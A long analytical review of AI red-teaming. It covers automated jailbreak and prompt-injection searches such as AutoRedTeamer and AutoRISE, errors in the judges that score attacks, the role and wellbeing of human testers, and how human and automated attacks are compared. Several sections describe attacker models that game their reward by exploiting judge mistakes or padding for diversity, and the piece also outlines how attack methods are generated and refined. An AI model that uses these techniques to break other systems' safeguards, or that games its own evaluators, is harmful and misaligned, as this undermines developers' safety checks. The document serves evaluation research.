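The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower than that of rewarding success alone, but its attacks were much more varied. Both methods scored 100% when a goal counted as reached if any attack in the series worked.

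The table makes the method look better at achieving its goals than it was. When Beutel and colleagues judged the replies using each goal's own question, the attackers trained on series of attacks succeeded only 3% of the time. The reward had averaged two judges, the goal's question and the moderation tool, and the attackers mostly learned to set off the moderation tool and ignore the goal. The varied list of goals therefore influenced the attacks less than its length suggests. The prompt injection result is easier to interpret because the goal's question was the only judge of success. There, the full method succeeded in 35% of attacks, compared with 2% for an attacker without reinforcement learning.

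Diversity scores can be exploited in the same way. Beutel and colleagues noticed that an attacker could look more varied by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised long attacks. The curiosity method's attacks scored as diverse but seemed fairly uniform to a human reader. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards for differing from past attacks encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training continues. The problem was still there two years later. In some runs of *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, an extra reward for diversity improved both variety and success, but in others training collapsed and left a very poor attacker.

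Variety lowers the success rate per attack, but it can raise the number of different failures found. Wei and colleagues counted distinct, confirmed failures on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Their full search found 47 across all six categories, compared with 39 across four when they removed its diversity requirement. When they kept that requirement but removed the one for covering every category, the search found 44 failures in only two categories. Most of this evidence comes from one target, so the numbers may not carry over to others. Still, a team that reports only a success rate could prefer a search that finds fewer distinct failures.

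### Searching over methods instead of prompts

In all of these approaches, a person decides in advance how the search will make its attacks. More recent systems also search over attack methods. AutoRedTeamer, built by Zhou and colleagues, keeps a library of attack methods and a record of how each has performed, alone and in combination. When it receives a new request, it looks up similar past cases and picks the methods that worked on them, but it sometimes tries methods it has used less.

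A second agent expands the library. It searches for recent research on jailbreaks, rates each paper for novelty and reported results, and turns the promising ideas into code. It then tries each new method on part of HarmBench and reworks any that succeed less than 30% of the time. Zhou and colleagues started the library with four methods that people had devised, and the agent added eight.

On Llama-3.1-70B, AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 82% of requests, compared with 60% for PAIR and 67% for AutoDAN-Turbo, a method that builds up its own collection of strategies. AutoRedTeamer also had the highest success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 28% against 5% or less for the others. On GPT-4o, AutoDAN-Turbo did better, with 76% to AutoRedTeamer's 69%. AutoRedTeamer used 14 model calls per request on Llama, plus 82 to build its library, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo used about 60,000 for preparation.

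The library's growth explains only part of the result. The system scored 75% on Llama with just the four original methods and 78% with just the agent's additions. The agent can evidently build a useful library without the starting set, but it gets many of its ideas from published research, so people still did much of the inventing.

*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) describes AutoRISE, a system in which a coding agent edits the program that generates the attacks. The agent can change a setting, add a method, combine several methods or write rules for choosing between them. A separate program, which the agent cannot edit, runs the attacks for five minutes and computes a score. Attack success makes up 60% of the score, and variety within the batch, difference from recent batches, the range of harms and the range of targets make up 10% each. If the score rises, the system keeps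 the edit. Otherwise, it restores the previous version. The agent also receives a breakdown of what worked on each target and writes notes for later rounds.

Gautam and colleagues tested whether this freedom mattered by running three versions for 30 rounds each on GPT-4.1. In the later rounds, 46% of attacks succeeded when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add new attack templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. These results are consistent with the freedom helping, though they cover only one target.

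Gautam and colleagues developed attacks on four models, selected 200 successful prompts and sent them to five other models. They also sent those five models several existing sets of jailbreak prompts. On average, the success rate of the 200 prompts was 17.0 percentage points higher than that of JBDistill-Bench, the strongest existing set. The figures below are the percentage of prompts that succeeded.

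| Target | AutoRISE | JBDistill-Bench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0 | 37.0 | +51.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 65.0 | 41.6 | +23.4 |
| Grok 4 | 21.0 | 10.6 | +10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 | +1.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 23.0 | 24.6 | −1.6 |
| Average | 40.0 | 23.0 | +17.0 |

Three-fifths of the total gain comes from GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4.1, which was one of the four models AutoRISE had already been run against. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the average lead is 8.5 points. The comparison is also between fixed lists of prompts, since none of the baselines could adapt to the targets. It shows that AutoRISE produced a stronger list, but not that it would beat rival searches given the same budget and target.

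AutoRISE was much less successful against better-defended models. In a second run, it searched for prompts that worked on GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, where its starting methods succeeded only 1–2% of the time. The agent eventually devised two new methods that accounted for 97% of that run's successes. The resulting prompts worked 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, 26.8% on o4-mini and 8.5% on GPT-5.2, which was not used in the search. When Gautam and colleagues sent the successful prompts to GPT-5.4 again, only about 29% worked a second time, although the overall success rates stayed stable.

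The two runs together cost $116 and took about 15 hours. More than half of the money went on judging the answers.

### When the judge is wrong

Each of these searches is guided by its judge's verdicts. Some judges are simple programs, such as one that checks whether a reply contains a social security number. For most harms, the judge is a trained classifier or a language model with written instructions, and it can miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* reports that a chatbot, asked how to tell whether a cat was a good friend, replied politely that cats cannot be friends with humans. The classifier put the probability that this reply was toxic at 0.9871.

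In a single test, an occasional false alarm does little damage. A search is different because it tries many attacks and keeps the ones that score well, including those that scored well by mistake. Suppose a target never fails, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction f of its answers. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

With f = 1%, that chance is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. After 500 attempts per request, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on almost every request, even if nobody had tried to deceive the judge.

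If the judge's score also guides the next attack, the search can drift towards answers that the judge scores wrongly. An attacker in training gets the same reward for a harmful answer as for a harmless one that the judge marks as harmful, and the harmless one may be easier to obtain. Beutel and colleagues warn that their own method carries this risk. They found some anecdotal evidence that giving the judge narrower questions reduced it, but they consider the problem open.

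*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how often judges make such mistakes. Its researchers ran five attack methods on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and collected answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. A check of 90 labelling assignments found 95% agreement on whether the answers were harmful.

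By the study's counts, people found only 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful, or about 22%. The text reverses the percentages, but it also reports fewer answers at higher ratings, which fits the counts. The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Combining them didn't solve the problem, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

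Every answer in the study had already set off one judge, so the sample left out the plain refusals that make up most replies and are much easier to classify. The figures therefore don't mean that judges get half of all answers wrong. The human raters also counted an answer as harmful if it was an attempt to comply, even if its instructions would never work. A judge designed to detect usable help would classify such answers differently without necessarily being wrong. The study is most informative about flagged answers, which are the ones that a search keeps and that red teamers count in their reports.

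It also found signs that searches were exploiting the judge's errors. One method, Best-of-N, tries each request up to 10,000 times with small random changes. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Among methods that improve an attack step by step, people did not consistently rate the answers to later attacks as more harmful.

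Gautam and colleagues took more care than most over their judges. AutoRISE uses three language models from different companies and counts an attack as successful only if at least two of them agree. Under an early version of the instructions, the judges often counted an answer as harmful because it discussed a dangerous subject. The team rewrote the instructions to ask whether the answer would help someone do harm, and checked both versions on 1,100 answers that people had already labelled. The judges' *precision*, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful, rose from 66.5% to 91.3%. But those answers came from existing test sets, so the check doesn't measure how the judges perform on attacks that a search selected because these same judges scored them highly.

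People can correct for much of this without reading every answer. Perez and colleagues advised using a classifier that raises many false alarms only to pick out candidates for people or other classifiers to confirm. It takes less work to have people label a random sample of the flagged answers to estimate the judge's precision. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects a reported success rate by multiplying it by that figure. If a judge flags the answers to 60% of requests as successes and people agree with half of the flagged answers, the corrected rate is 30%.

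The study also recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each has a 25% chance of being a real success, one flagged answer is weak evidence, but ten give a 94% chance of at least one real success. This assumes the judge's errors are independent. A judge that misreads one answer to a request may well misread the next nine for the same reason, so someone should still read a few.

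Another safeguard is to grade the final attacks with a different judge from the one that guided the search. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* used a language model as the judge during training, then graded attacks on unfamiliar goals with detectors from garak, a separate testing tool. The trained attacker still did better than the original model, which makes it less likely that it had only learned to exploit one judge's weaknesses.

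Checking only the flagged answers can't reveal harmful ones that the classifier missed. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the score at which the classifier flags an answer, which catches more real failures but also creates more false alarms for people to check. To estimate how many failures are still missed, people must also read a sample of the unflagged answers, most of which will be ordinary refusals.

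## What do human testers bring?

A red team of chemists will find different failures from a red team of hackers, so an organisation's choice of testers partly determines its results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people. Some organisers asked for no particular expertise, while others wanted licensed professionals or security specialists. Testers had between thirty minutes and two weeks.

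Human testers fall into five broad groups, although one person may belong to several. Subject experts know a field in which a model could do harm and can spot errors that others might miss. In the AI Democracy Projects, which Singh and colleagues describe, state and local election officials joined AI and election experts to compare five models' answers to the same questions. An official is more likely than a hacker to notice a voter registration deadline that sounds right but is wrong.

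Professional attackers come from computer security and tend to look at the whole product. Microsoft's red team, which has tested more than 100 AI products since 2018, describes a video service that ran an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. The old version let an attacker send requests from the company's server. Someone who only read the model's replies would probably have missed this flaw.

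Crowd workers take small jobs through online platforms, usually without special training. A company can hire hundreds of them quickly, and they can produce many attacks involving familiar subjects such as insults and prejudice.

Contest entrants compete for prizes or points, and they may keep trying long after a crowd worker on a fixed fee would have moved on. This makes contests a good way to find new routes past a safeguard. But the organisers need a result they can score. One global contest challenged entrants to make models print a set phrase. Anyone can check whether the phrase appeared, but printing it harms nobody, so a win shows only that the defence can fail.

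Members of the public bring knowledge of their own lives and communities. They are best suited to finding failures that affect people like them, including ones a technical team would not recognise as harmful.

### An early study with 324 crowd workers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the first large studies of human testers, run at Anthropic. Anthropic hired 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker talked to an AI assistant and tried to make it say something offensive or harmful. The instructions suggested some topics but did not define harm. At every turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one, which gave the worker two chances per turn and gave Anthropic data for training safer models. At the end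 of the conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (unsuccessful) to 4 (very successful).

The workers made 38,961 attacks without knowing which model they faced. Ganguli and colleagues had built four versions of the assistant, each in three sizes:

- a nearly plain language model;
- the same model with 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant placed before the conversation;
- a version that wrote 16 replies and offered the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful;
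- a version that had learned, through reinforcement learning, to write replies that the scoring model rated highly.

The version that chose from 16 replies was the hardest to attack, though often because its answers were evasive. The 14 examples made little difference, which surprised the team because the same technique had made models less toxic in earlier tests with fixed prompts. The team suggests that those prompts may have been less adversarial than a conversation with a person. If so, the workers exposed a weak safeguard that had looked effective on a benchmark.

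Ganguli and colleagues also report that the models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, while the other versions did not. That trend appeared in the scoring model's ratings, but the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The workers' ratings are the more independent check, since the training had rewarded those models for responses that the scoring model rated highly, so the lack of a clear trend in them makes the result less convincing.

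Workers considered about 35% of their attacks successful, but other people often disagreed. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 transcripts and rated the attack on the same scale the workers used. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a statistic on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the team reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating.

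The reviewers also labelled the subject of each attack. Discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common. Attempts to get help with lying, cheating and other non-violent misconduct succeeded relatively often, perhaps because the harm was subtler.

### Knowing what to ask, and whether the answer is right

The crowd workers missed attacks that testers with technical knowledge would probably have tried. The models had learned partly from computer code, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs. The workers' data also lacked a kind of attack that Anthropic's own staff found in informal testing, where one model produced offensive material when asked to play a malevolent character. The team could have told the workers to try code, but it had kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity.

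Testers also need expertise to judge the model's answers. Some workers asked how to make a bomb or methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether those workers could judge the replies. A tester who knows no chemistry may report a plausible but wrong answer as a serious failure, or dismiss a reply that looks vague but contains the one detail a specialist would recognise as the hard part.

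Even everyday facts can need checking. The team found 916 attacks that tried to extract personal information. Some of the addresses in the replies were made up, but the team could not easily check whether details such as social security numbers were real. They removed the suspect details from the public data anyway.

Experts are especially useful for judging how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. In a 2023 exercise at RAND, which Singh and colleagues summarise, people played malicious actors planning a biological attack. RAND then compared the plans made with and without a language model. Whoever compares such plans has to know which steps would work, because a longer or more fluent plan is not necessarily more dangerous.

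Automated testing still requires this knowledge. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said that experts must supply the first examples and principles for automated tools in any field that has no data yet. According to Singh and colleagues, people who know how models work have a better idea of where to look, but they can become complacent and concentrate on the kinds of failure they already know.

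Some judgements depend more on understanding people than on technical knowledge. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes the experience of Microsoft's red team, gives the example of deciding whether a reply would make someone uncomfortable, or how it would come across in a different setting. It argues that only people can assess the full range of ways users might interact with a system. This is a practitioner's opinion, not a test result, but showing that a software judge could do the same would at least require human ratings.

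### Language and culture

A tester who does not know a culture may miss the harm in an output. In the Adversarial Nibbler challenge of July 2023, members of the public looked for innocent-seeming requests that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. One ordinary request for a picture of people eating certain foods produced a racist stereotype of Black people, which a tester unfamiliar with the stereotype might not have recognized.

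*Anecdoctoring* (2025) points out that red teamers work disproportionately in English, which contributes to models being less safe in other languages. Researchers have responded by translating English attack prompts, which solves part of the problem. But false claims differ between places as well as between languages, so a translated prompt may ask about a rumour that nobody in the country has heard and miss the one that is spreading there. *Anecdoctoring* instead draws its prompts from real fact checks, which researchers can update as new rumours appear.

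*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that current red teaming focuses too narrowly on technical exploits and malicious attacks, and that tests with no particular user in mind can miss replies that are inappropriate for someone's age or culture. It recommends involving more diverse groups of people and having experts in the relevant field define the risks. The argument is plausible, but it does not show how many more failures those people would find.

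To measure how testers' backgrounds affect their attacks, researchers have to compare testers who differ in background but have the same task. Ganguli and colleagues could not do this. Their testers all lived in the United States, and about two-thirds of those who answered a demographic survey had a college degree, twice the national share. The survey was also anonymous, so the team could not link a tester's background to that tester's attacks.

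*STAR* (2024) allows this comparison because, for attacks aimed at a particular demographic group, members of that group made half and outsiders made the other half. If only group members had attacked, nobody could tell whether the results came from who the testers were or from the subject of the attacks. *STAR* matched the people who labelled the replies in a similar way. Each conversation received two labels, and an arbitrator resolved disagreements.

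### What public events can find

Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants, observed three public red-teaming events, and traced how earlier events had developed. The interviewees included security specialists, people who audit algorithms, and company staff working on AI safety and ethics.

The best-known public red-teaming exercise took place at DEF CON in August 2023. Participants attacked models from eight developers and looked for 21 kinds of flaw, including bias and factual errors. The organisers scored it like a hacking contest and afterwards published the conversations that produced harmful content. In 2024 Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers, used that data to create a bug bounty programme.

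An event in the Greenwood District of Tulsa, Oklahoma, was more cooperative. SeedAI, which had helped to run the DEF CON event, worked with a local organisation, Black Tech Street. Participants attacked models and explored how they might use them in areas of Black life. The organisers could learn which uses people cared about, which a scored contest reveals little about.

Events like these can find failures that a company's staff had not thought of, but they cannot show how often users will encounter them. An auditor gave Singh and colleagues the example of a model that draws every nurse as a white woman. The bias is a flaw either way, but how much it matters depends partly on whether people ask for pictures of nurses. The auditor wanted an imaginative exercise before release and a study of real users afterwards.

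The public also gets involved late, because community events are easier to organise after a product's release. Singh and colleagues value these events as public education but object that they let people judge finished systems without giving them a say in what companies build. The educational benefit is real, but a developer should not count attendance as evidence of safety, since a crowd can learn a lot about chatbots without testing any one risk thoroughly.

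### Time, money and repeatability

People write attacks more slowly than software does. Anthropic's crowd workers could complete at least two tasks an hour, each made up of five attack conversations. At ten attacks an hour, the whole collection would have taken about 3,900 hours. In the same year, DeepMind's attacker model wrote half a million questions from a one-line instruction.

The crowd workers cost Anthropic at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Costs like these limit how often a company can use human testers. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that their team red-teams only major releases, because testing every small change would be expensive and slow down experiments.

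Skill and effort also vary widely between testers. About 50 of Anthropic's 324 testers made roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of over 600 each, and some testers were much better than others at getting harmful replies. The team checked that these differences did not explain its main results, but most of the ideas for attacks still came from this small group. Pay narrowed the range of ideas further, because Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations and so gained by working fast. Some reused one template for insults and changed a word or two each time.

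A second team may not reproduce the first team's findings, because its members have different knowledge and may get different instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues observe that two exercises testing the same system for the same kind of harm can have instructions with almost nothing in common. To see whether this matters, they adapted the instructions from five human exercises to different harms and gave them to a software attacker. They used the same attacker and method for all 22,500 attacks.

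Instructions that included examples were associated with more successful attacks, and instructions that defined the harm with fewer. Short and long instructions both did better than medium-length ones. People may react differently from software, and because the five original sets of instructions differed in many ways, it is hard to attribute the effect to any one feature. Even so, a company that hires new testers and rewrites their instructions cannot tell whether a lower success rate comes from a safer model, a weaker team or the wording.

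### The strain on testers

Red teamers have to read material that most people avoid, and often have to help create it. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. Nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red teaming. The typical red teamer in the survey spent 15 hours a week with the material, in daily stretches of about an hour and a half, compared with three and a half hours for the whole sample.

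The red teamers worked shorter hours but were still affected. One described reading white supremacist blogs to learn how the bloggers used language, then bringing that knowledge back to the team. Zhang and colleagues found that the better someone was at the work, the worse they could feel about what they had made a model produce. People in all three jobs described guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and a constant alertness to danger. Those who worked with the material for longer tended to sleep worse, although most people rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts. The survey included only nine red teamers, too few to show how common these problems are among them.

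*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red teaming strains people differently from content moderation, because red teamers play the attacker and draw the material out themselves, whereas moderators read what someone else has written. The paper cites a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. Participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker but still present when she communicated only by text. This makes it plausible that a red teamer could feel guilty without having hurt anyone. But the experiment measured stress during a short session, so it is poor evidence of lasting harm.

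The results of Anthropic's crowd study were more positive. On a scale from 0 to 4, its reviewers rated feeling upset at 0.31 on average and feeling attentive at 1.73, and several said the work was fun. However, the figures come from 49 optional responses by 15 people, who were reading transcripts and could skip any that looked unpleasant. They are weak evidence about how months of inventing attacks would affect someone. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects, and *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) notes that non-disclosure agreements often hide how red teamers work.

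This burden can fall unfairly within a diverse team, because the people best able to recognise an attack on a group may also be the ones it hurts most. A red teamer told Zhang and colleagues that a team should not consist entirely of white men, but also that repeatedly seeing offensive material about your own group can have a long-term effect.

### What employers do about it

Anthropic warned its crowd workers about what they might see, let them choose subjects they could tolerate, and encouraged them to take breaks. It paid reviewers by the hour, because quotas can add to the stress, and gave them a chat channel for talking to each other and the researchers. The Mechanical Turk workers who wrote attacks were not paid by the hour.

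Red teamers do not always use the support they are offered. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, all nine red teamers had access to professional support such as therapy, but only five had used it. One interviewee found the sessions a waste of time because they could not cover problems from outside work. Others valued group therapy or coaching. Zhang and colleagues recommend telling recruits plainly what the job involves and letting workers adjust their tools to limit what they see. Pendse and colleagues go further and treat mental health as a matter of workplace safety, for which the employer is responsible. They draw coping strategies from actors, therapists and conflict photographers, whose work makes similar demands.

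Some measures that protect testers also change how they test. One red teamer liked working from a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring not to have written them. But a tester who only runs a list can't follow up on a surprising reply, and the ability to do so is much of the reason for using a person. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) suggests having testers write attacks from the point of view of an invented character. Practitioners felt that describing the character in the third person gave them some distance from the material, though this is an impression and not a measured effect on their health.

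*Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) proposed a workshop at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers. The workshop would look at how to test more systems without losing human expertise or wearing out the testers. Participants would work on shared libraries of scenarios, role prompts for red teamers, and ways to check automated tests against expert judgement. Automation could spare people from writing the worst prompts but, as Zhang and colleagues warn, it could also leave them with more to read, because thousands of automated attacks produce thousands of replies that someone may have to check.

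## Do people or software find more failures?

Published comparisons of people and software reach opposite conclusions, largely because they use different measures. Some report the share of attempts that succeed. Others count the scenarios in which an attacker succeeded at least once, where a scenario is a specific target and goal, such as getting an email assistant to forward a private file. A tester can also count distinct failures, so that fifty reworded copies of one attack count once, or record the time and money spent before the first success.

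### How the number of attempts changes the result

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success has the same form as the chance of a false alarm in a long search:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. An attacker with 500 attempts at each scenario will break almost all of them, while an equally skilled attacker with one attempt at each will break about one in a hundred.

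*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers do compare figures of these two kinds. One team reported that its jailbreak method worked on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, and a rival method on 31%. For its own method, the team had drawn 392 replies per request and judged the most promising one, while the rival method got one reply per request. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success, so the team could have reported a large lead even if its method was no better.

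Chouldechova and colleagues then tried a much cruder method on another Llama 2 model, sending each of 160 requests 50 times without changing the wording. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on that model with about as many attempts, though with a different judge. Both figures overstate the attacker's success, since some of the 160 requests were harmless and the model had answered 31% of them on the first try. Still, most of the best method's success may have come from repetition rather than skill. Repetition may also explain why software finds more failures than people when it does.

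An invented example shows how the ranking can flip. A person and a program attack the same ten scenarios.

| Measure | Person | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 | 10,000 |
| Successful attempts | 20 | 200 |
| Success per attempt | 10% | 2% |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 6 | 9 |
| Distinct techniques that worked | 5 | 2 |
| Time to first success | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Cost | $1,000 | $150 |

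The person succeeded on a larger share of attempts and with more distinct techniques, while the program broke more scenarios in less time and at lower cost. The program's results are more useful to a developer who wants to know whether these ten scenarios are safe, because it broke three more of them. For deciding what to repair, the person's 20 successes are more useful than the program's 200, because they expose five weaknesses rather than two.

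*AutoPI* (2026), which describes an automated attacker for prompt injection, treats the share of scenarios broken and the number of working techniques as separate measures. It argues that most publicly available attackers have pursued the share of scenarios broken and left the number of techniques implicit. The studies that compare people with software have the same gap, since they report scenarios, attempts and sometimes time, but not how many different weaknesses each side found.

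### Running the same attack fifty times

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. Suppose one attacker's prompts each work 10% of the time, while another attacker draws from a large collection in which one prompt in ten always works and the rest never do. Both succeed on 10% of attempts. If each sends ten different prompts once, each has about a 65% chance of at least one success. If each picks one prompt at random and sends it ten times, the first attacker still has a 65% chance, but the second has only 10%, because repeating a prompt from the collection doesn't change its result.

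Telling such attackers apart requires running each attack more than once. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times against a simulated application, starting a new conversation with a new random seed each time. They used each attack's success rate across its 50 runs to estimate its underlying chance of success, which they call "discoverability".

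Many of the attacks had success rates close to zero, while another group succeeded considerably more often. The average of all 384 rates, which is the ordinary success rate per attempt, hides this split. Running each attack only once would also have mislabelled some as weak or strong, because the same attack can succeed on one run and fail on another.

Freenor and colleagues tested whether the extra runs were useful. They chose pairs of similarly worded attacks with very different success rates, showed them to GPT-4o, and asked it to improve the attacker's instructions. The new instructions produced more reliable attacks. Pairs chosen from single runs also helped, but less. This is decent evidence that repetition provides real information, although GPT-4o was the attacker, the target and the judge, and a company's commercial AI product line funded the work.

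The method requires many runs, 19,200 for one attacker and one target. It also can't distinguish attacks that rarely work from attacks that never work, since an attack that works 2% of the time has a 36% chance of failing all 50 runs.

To compare people and software, the organisers could take every attack that either side reports as successful and rerun each one the same number of times. Rerunning matters most for software, because a search with thousands of attempts will keep some attacks that worked once by luck, as AutoRISE's did against GPT-5.4. People can make the opposite mistake and drop a good attack after one refusal.

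Judges can also distort a comparison. If a share α of attacks truly succeeds, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

(share of real successes it catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks on each of two systems truly succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The judge reports success rates of 46% for one system and 60% for the other because its mistakes are mostly missed successes on the first and mostly false alarms on the second. The same could happen when comparing human attackers with software. Some software adds strings of nonsense to its prompts, and the garbled replies these provoke may cause false alarms that a person's plain English would not.

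The main comparisons of people and software reduce this problem by using goals that a program can check, such as getting an agent to send an email or a chatbot to reveal a secret string. This leaves out subjects such as chemistry, where an expert's main advantage is recognising a dangerous answer.

### A crowd against one search

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. It reported that the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. An appendix compares human and automated attackers on 29 scenarios that both attempted. Each scenario combined a model and a defence with a prompt injection task from AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that CAISI also used.

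The people were entrants in an online contest with more than 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000. The software was an evolutionary search that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier attacks, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

Together, the entrants broke all 29 scenarios, while the search broke 69%. Only three people attempted every scenario. The best of them broke 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The gap between 75% and 69% is only about two scenarios, so it is weak evidence that the best person would win again.

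The crowd's 100% needs even more careful interpretation. Nasr and colleagues caution that hundreds of people could try a given scenario, whereas the search had a single run. If 100 people each have a 5% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one will do so more than 99% of the time. More runs would probably have helped the search too, because its results varied a lot between runs. Longer runs would have helped less, since most stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

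People also divided their effort unevenly among scenarios, while the search had the same budget for each. The best entrant's 75% may therefore include failures on scenarios they tried only briefly. Nasr and colleagues say the result would be more reliable if everyone had made the same number of attempts.

The people would have looked far worse if measured by success per attempt. In one of the contest's challenges, 0.2% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini succeeded. These rates are also hard to interpret because entrants earned more points for shorter attacks, so they had a reason to keep submitting after they succeeded. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, one defence appeared to raise the success rate from 29% to 44%. The defence may have been useless, but differences in who submitted, or how often, could also explain the increase.

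The number of queries to the first success can also be misleading. In a wider set of tests, the search took a median of 73.5 queries to succeed against GPT-5 Mini with a defence called Spotlighting, but that median covers only the 47% of scenarios where it succeeded. Because the search failed in more than half of the scenarios, the median over all of them would be above 800.

### Typed attacks and scripted attacks

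Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) found in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* that automated attempts did much better than manual ones. They studied the logs of Crucible, a free website run by their company, Dreadnode, where users try to make language models reveal a secret or break some other rule. Users can type into a chat window or send attempts from a program. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

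Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. To compare methods, Mulla and colleagues counted each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users succeeded in 47.6% of the cases where they only typed and 69.5% of the cases where they automated any of the work. The automated cases numbered 347, about one in twenty. Users mixed typing with scripts in 187 of these and solved 63.1% of them. They used scripts alone in the other 160 and solved 76.9%.

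Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so its overall lead did not come from concentrating on easy ones. Several of those 25 had only a handful of automated users, but the direction of the difference is consistent.

The study's weak point is that the researchers did not assign users to a method, but inferred from the logs who was automating. They counted a session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and one with ten or fewer as manual. A trained classifier, which relied most on the number of requests, and two language models sorted less obvious cases. Someone who failed and left after five prompts was therefore counted as manual, while a user who persisted was more likely to be counted as automated. People who can write an attack script may also be better attackers to begin with.

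Automated sessions could have succeeded more often only because they made more attempts. Mulla and colleagues give averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The first figure can't be an average over all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, almost twice the number in the whole dataset. Subtracting the manual attempts from the total leaves about 72 per automated session. If every attempt had a 1.97% chance of success, a session of 8 attempts would succeed about 15% of the time and a session of 72 about 76% of the time. That gap is much wider than the 22 points in the study, so the result gives no reason to think that an automated attempt is more likely to succeed than a manual one.

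When people succeeded, they looked faster, with a median time to a solution of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. The paper calls this 5.2 times faster, although its medians differ by a factor of nearly eight. As Mulla and colleagues acknowledge, the gap in times mostly reflects which challenges people automate. Few users would write a program for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes.

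Dreadnode has an interest in the answer, because it builds automated red-teaming software. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that Dreadnode's system ran 7,727 trials against one of Meta's models in about three hours. At ten attacks an hour, one of Anthropic's crowd workers would have needed more than 770 hours to make as many.

The Crucible study and the 29-scenario comparison conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures. On Crucible, "automated" meant that a person chose the approach, wrote or adapted a script, and often typed some of the attacks as well. That study therefore compares people who have a tool with people who don't, whereas the 29-scenario comparison by Nasr and colleagues tested people against a search that ran by itself.

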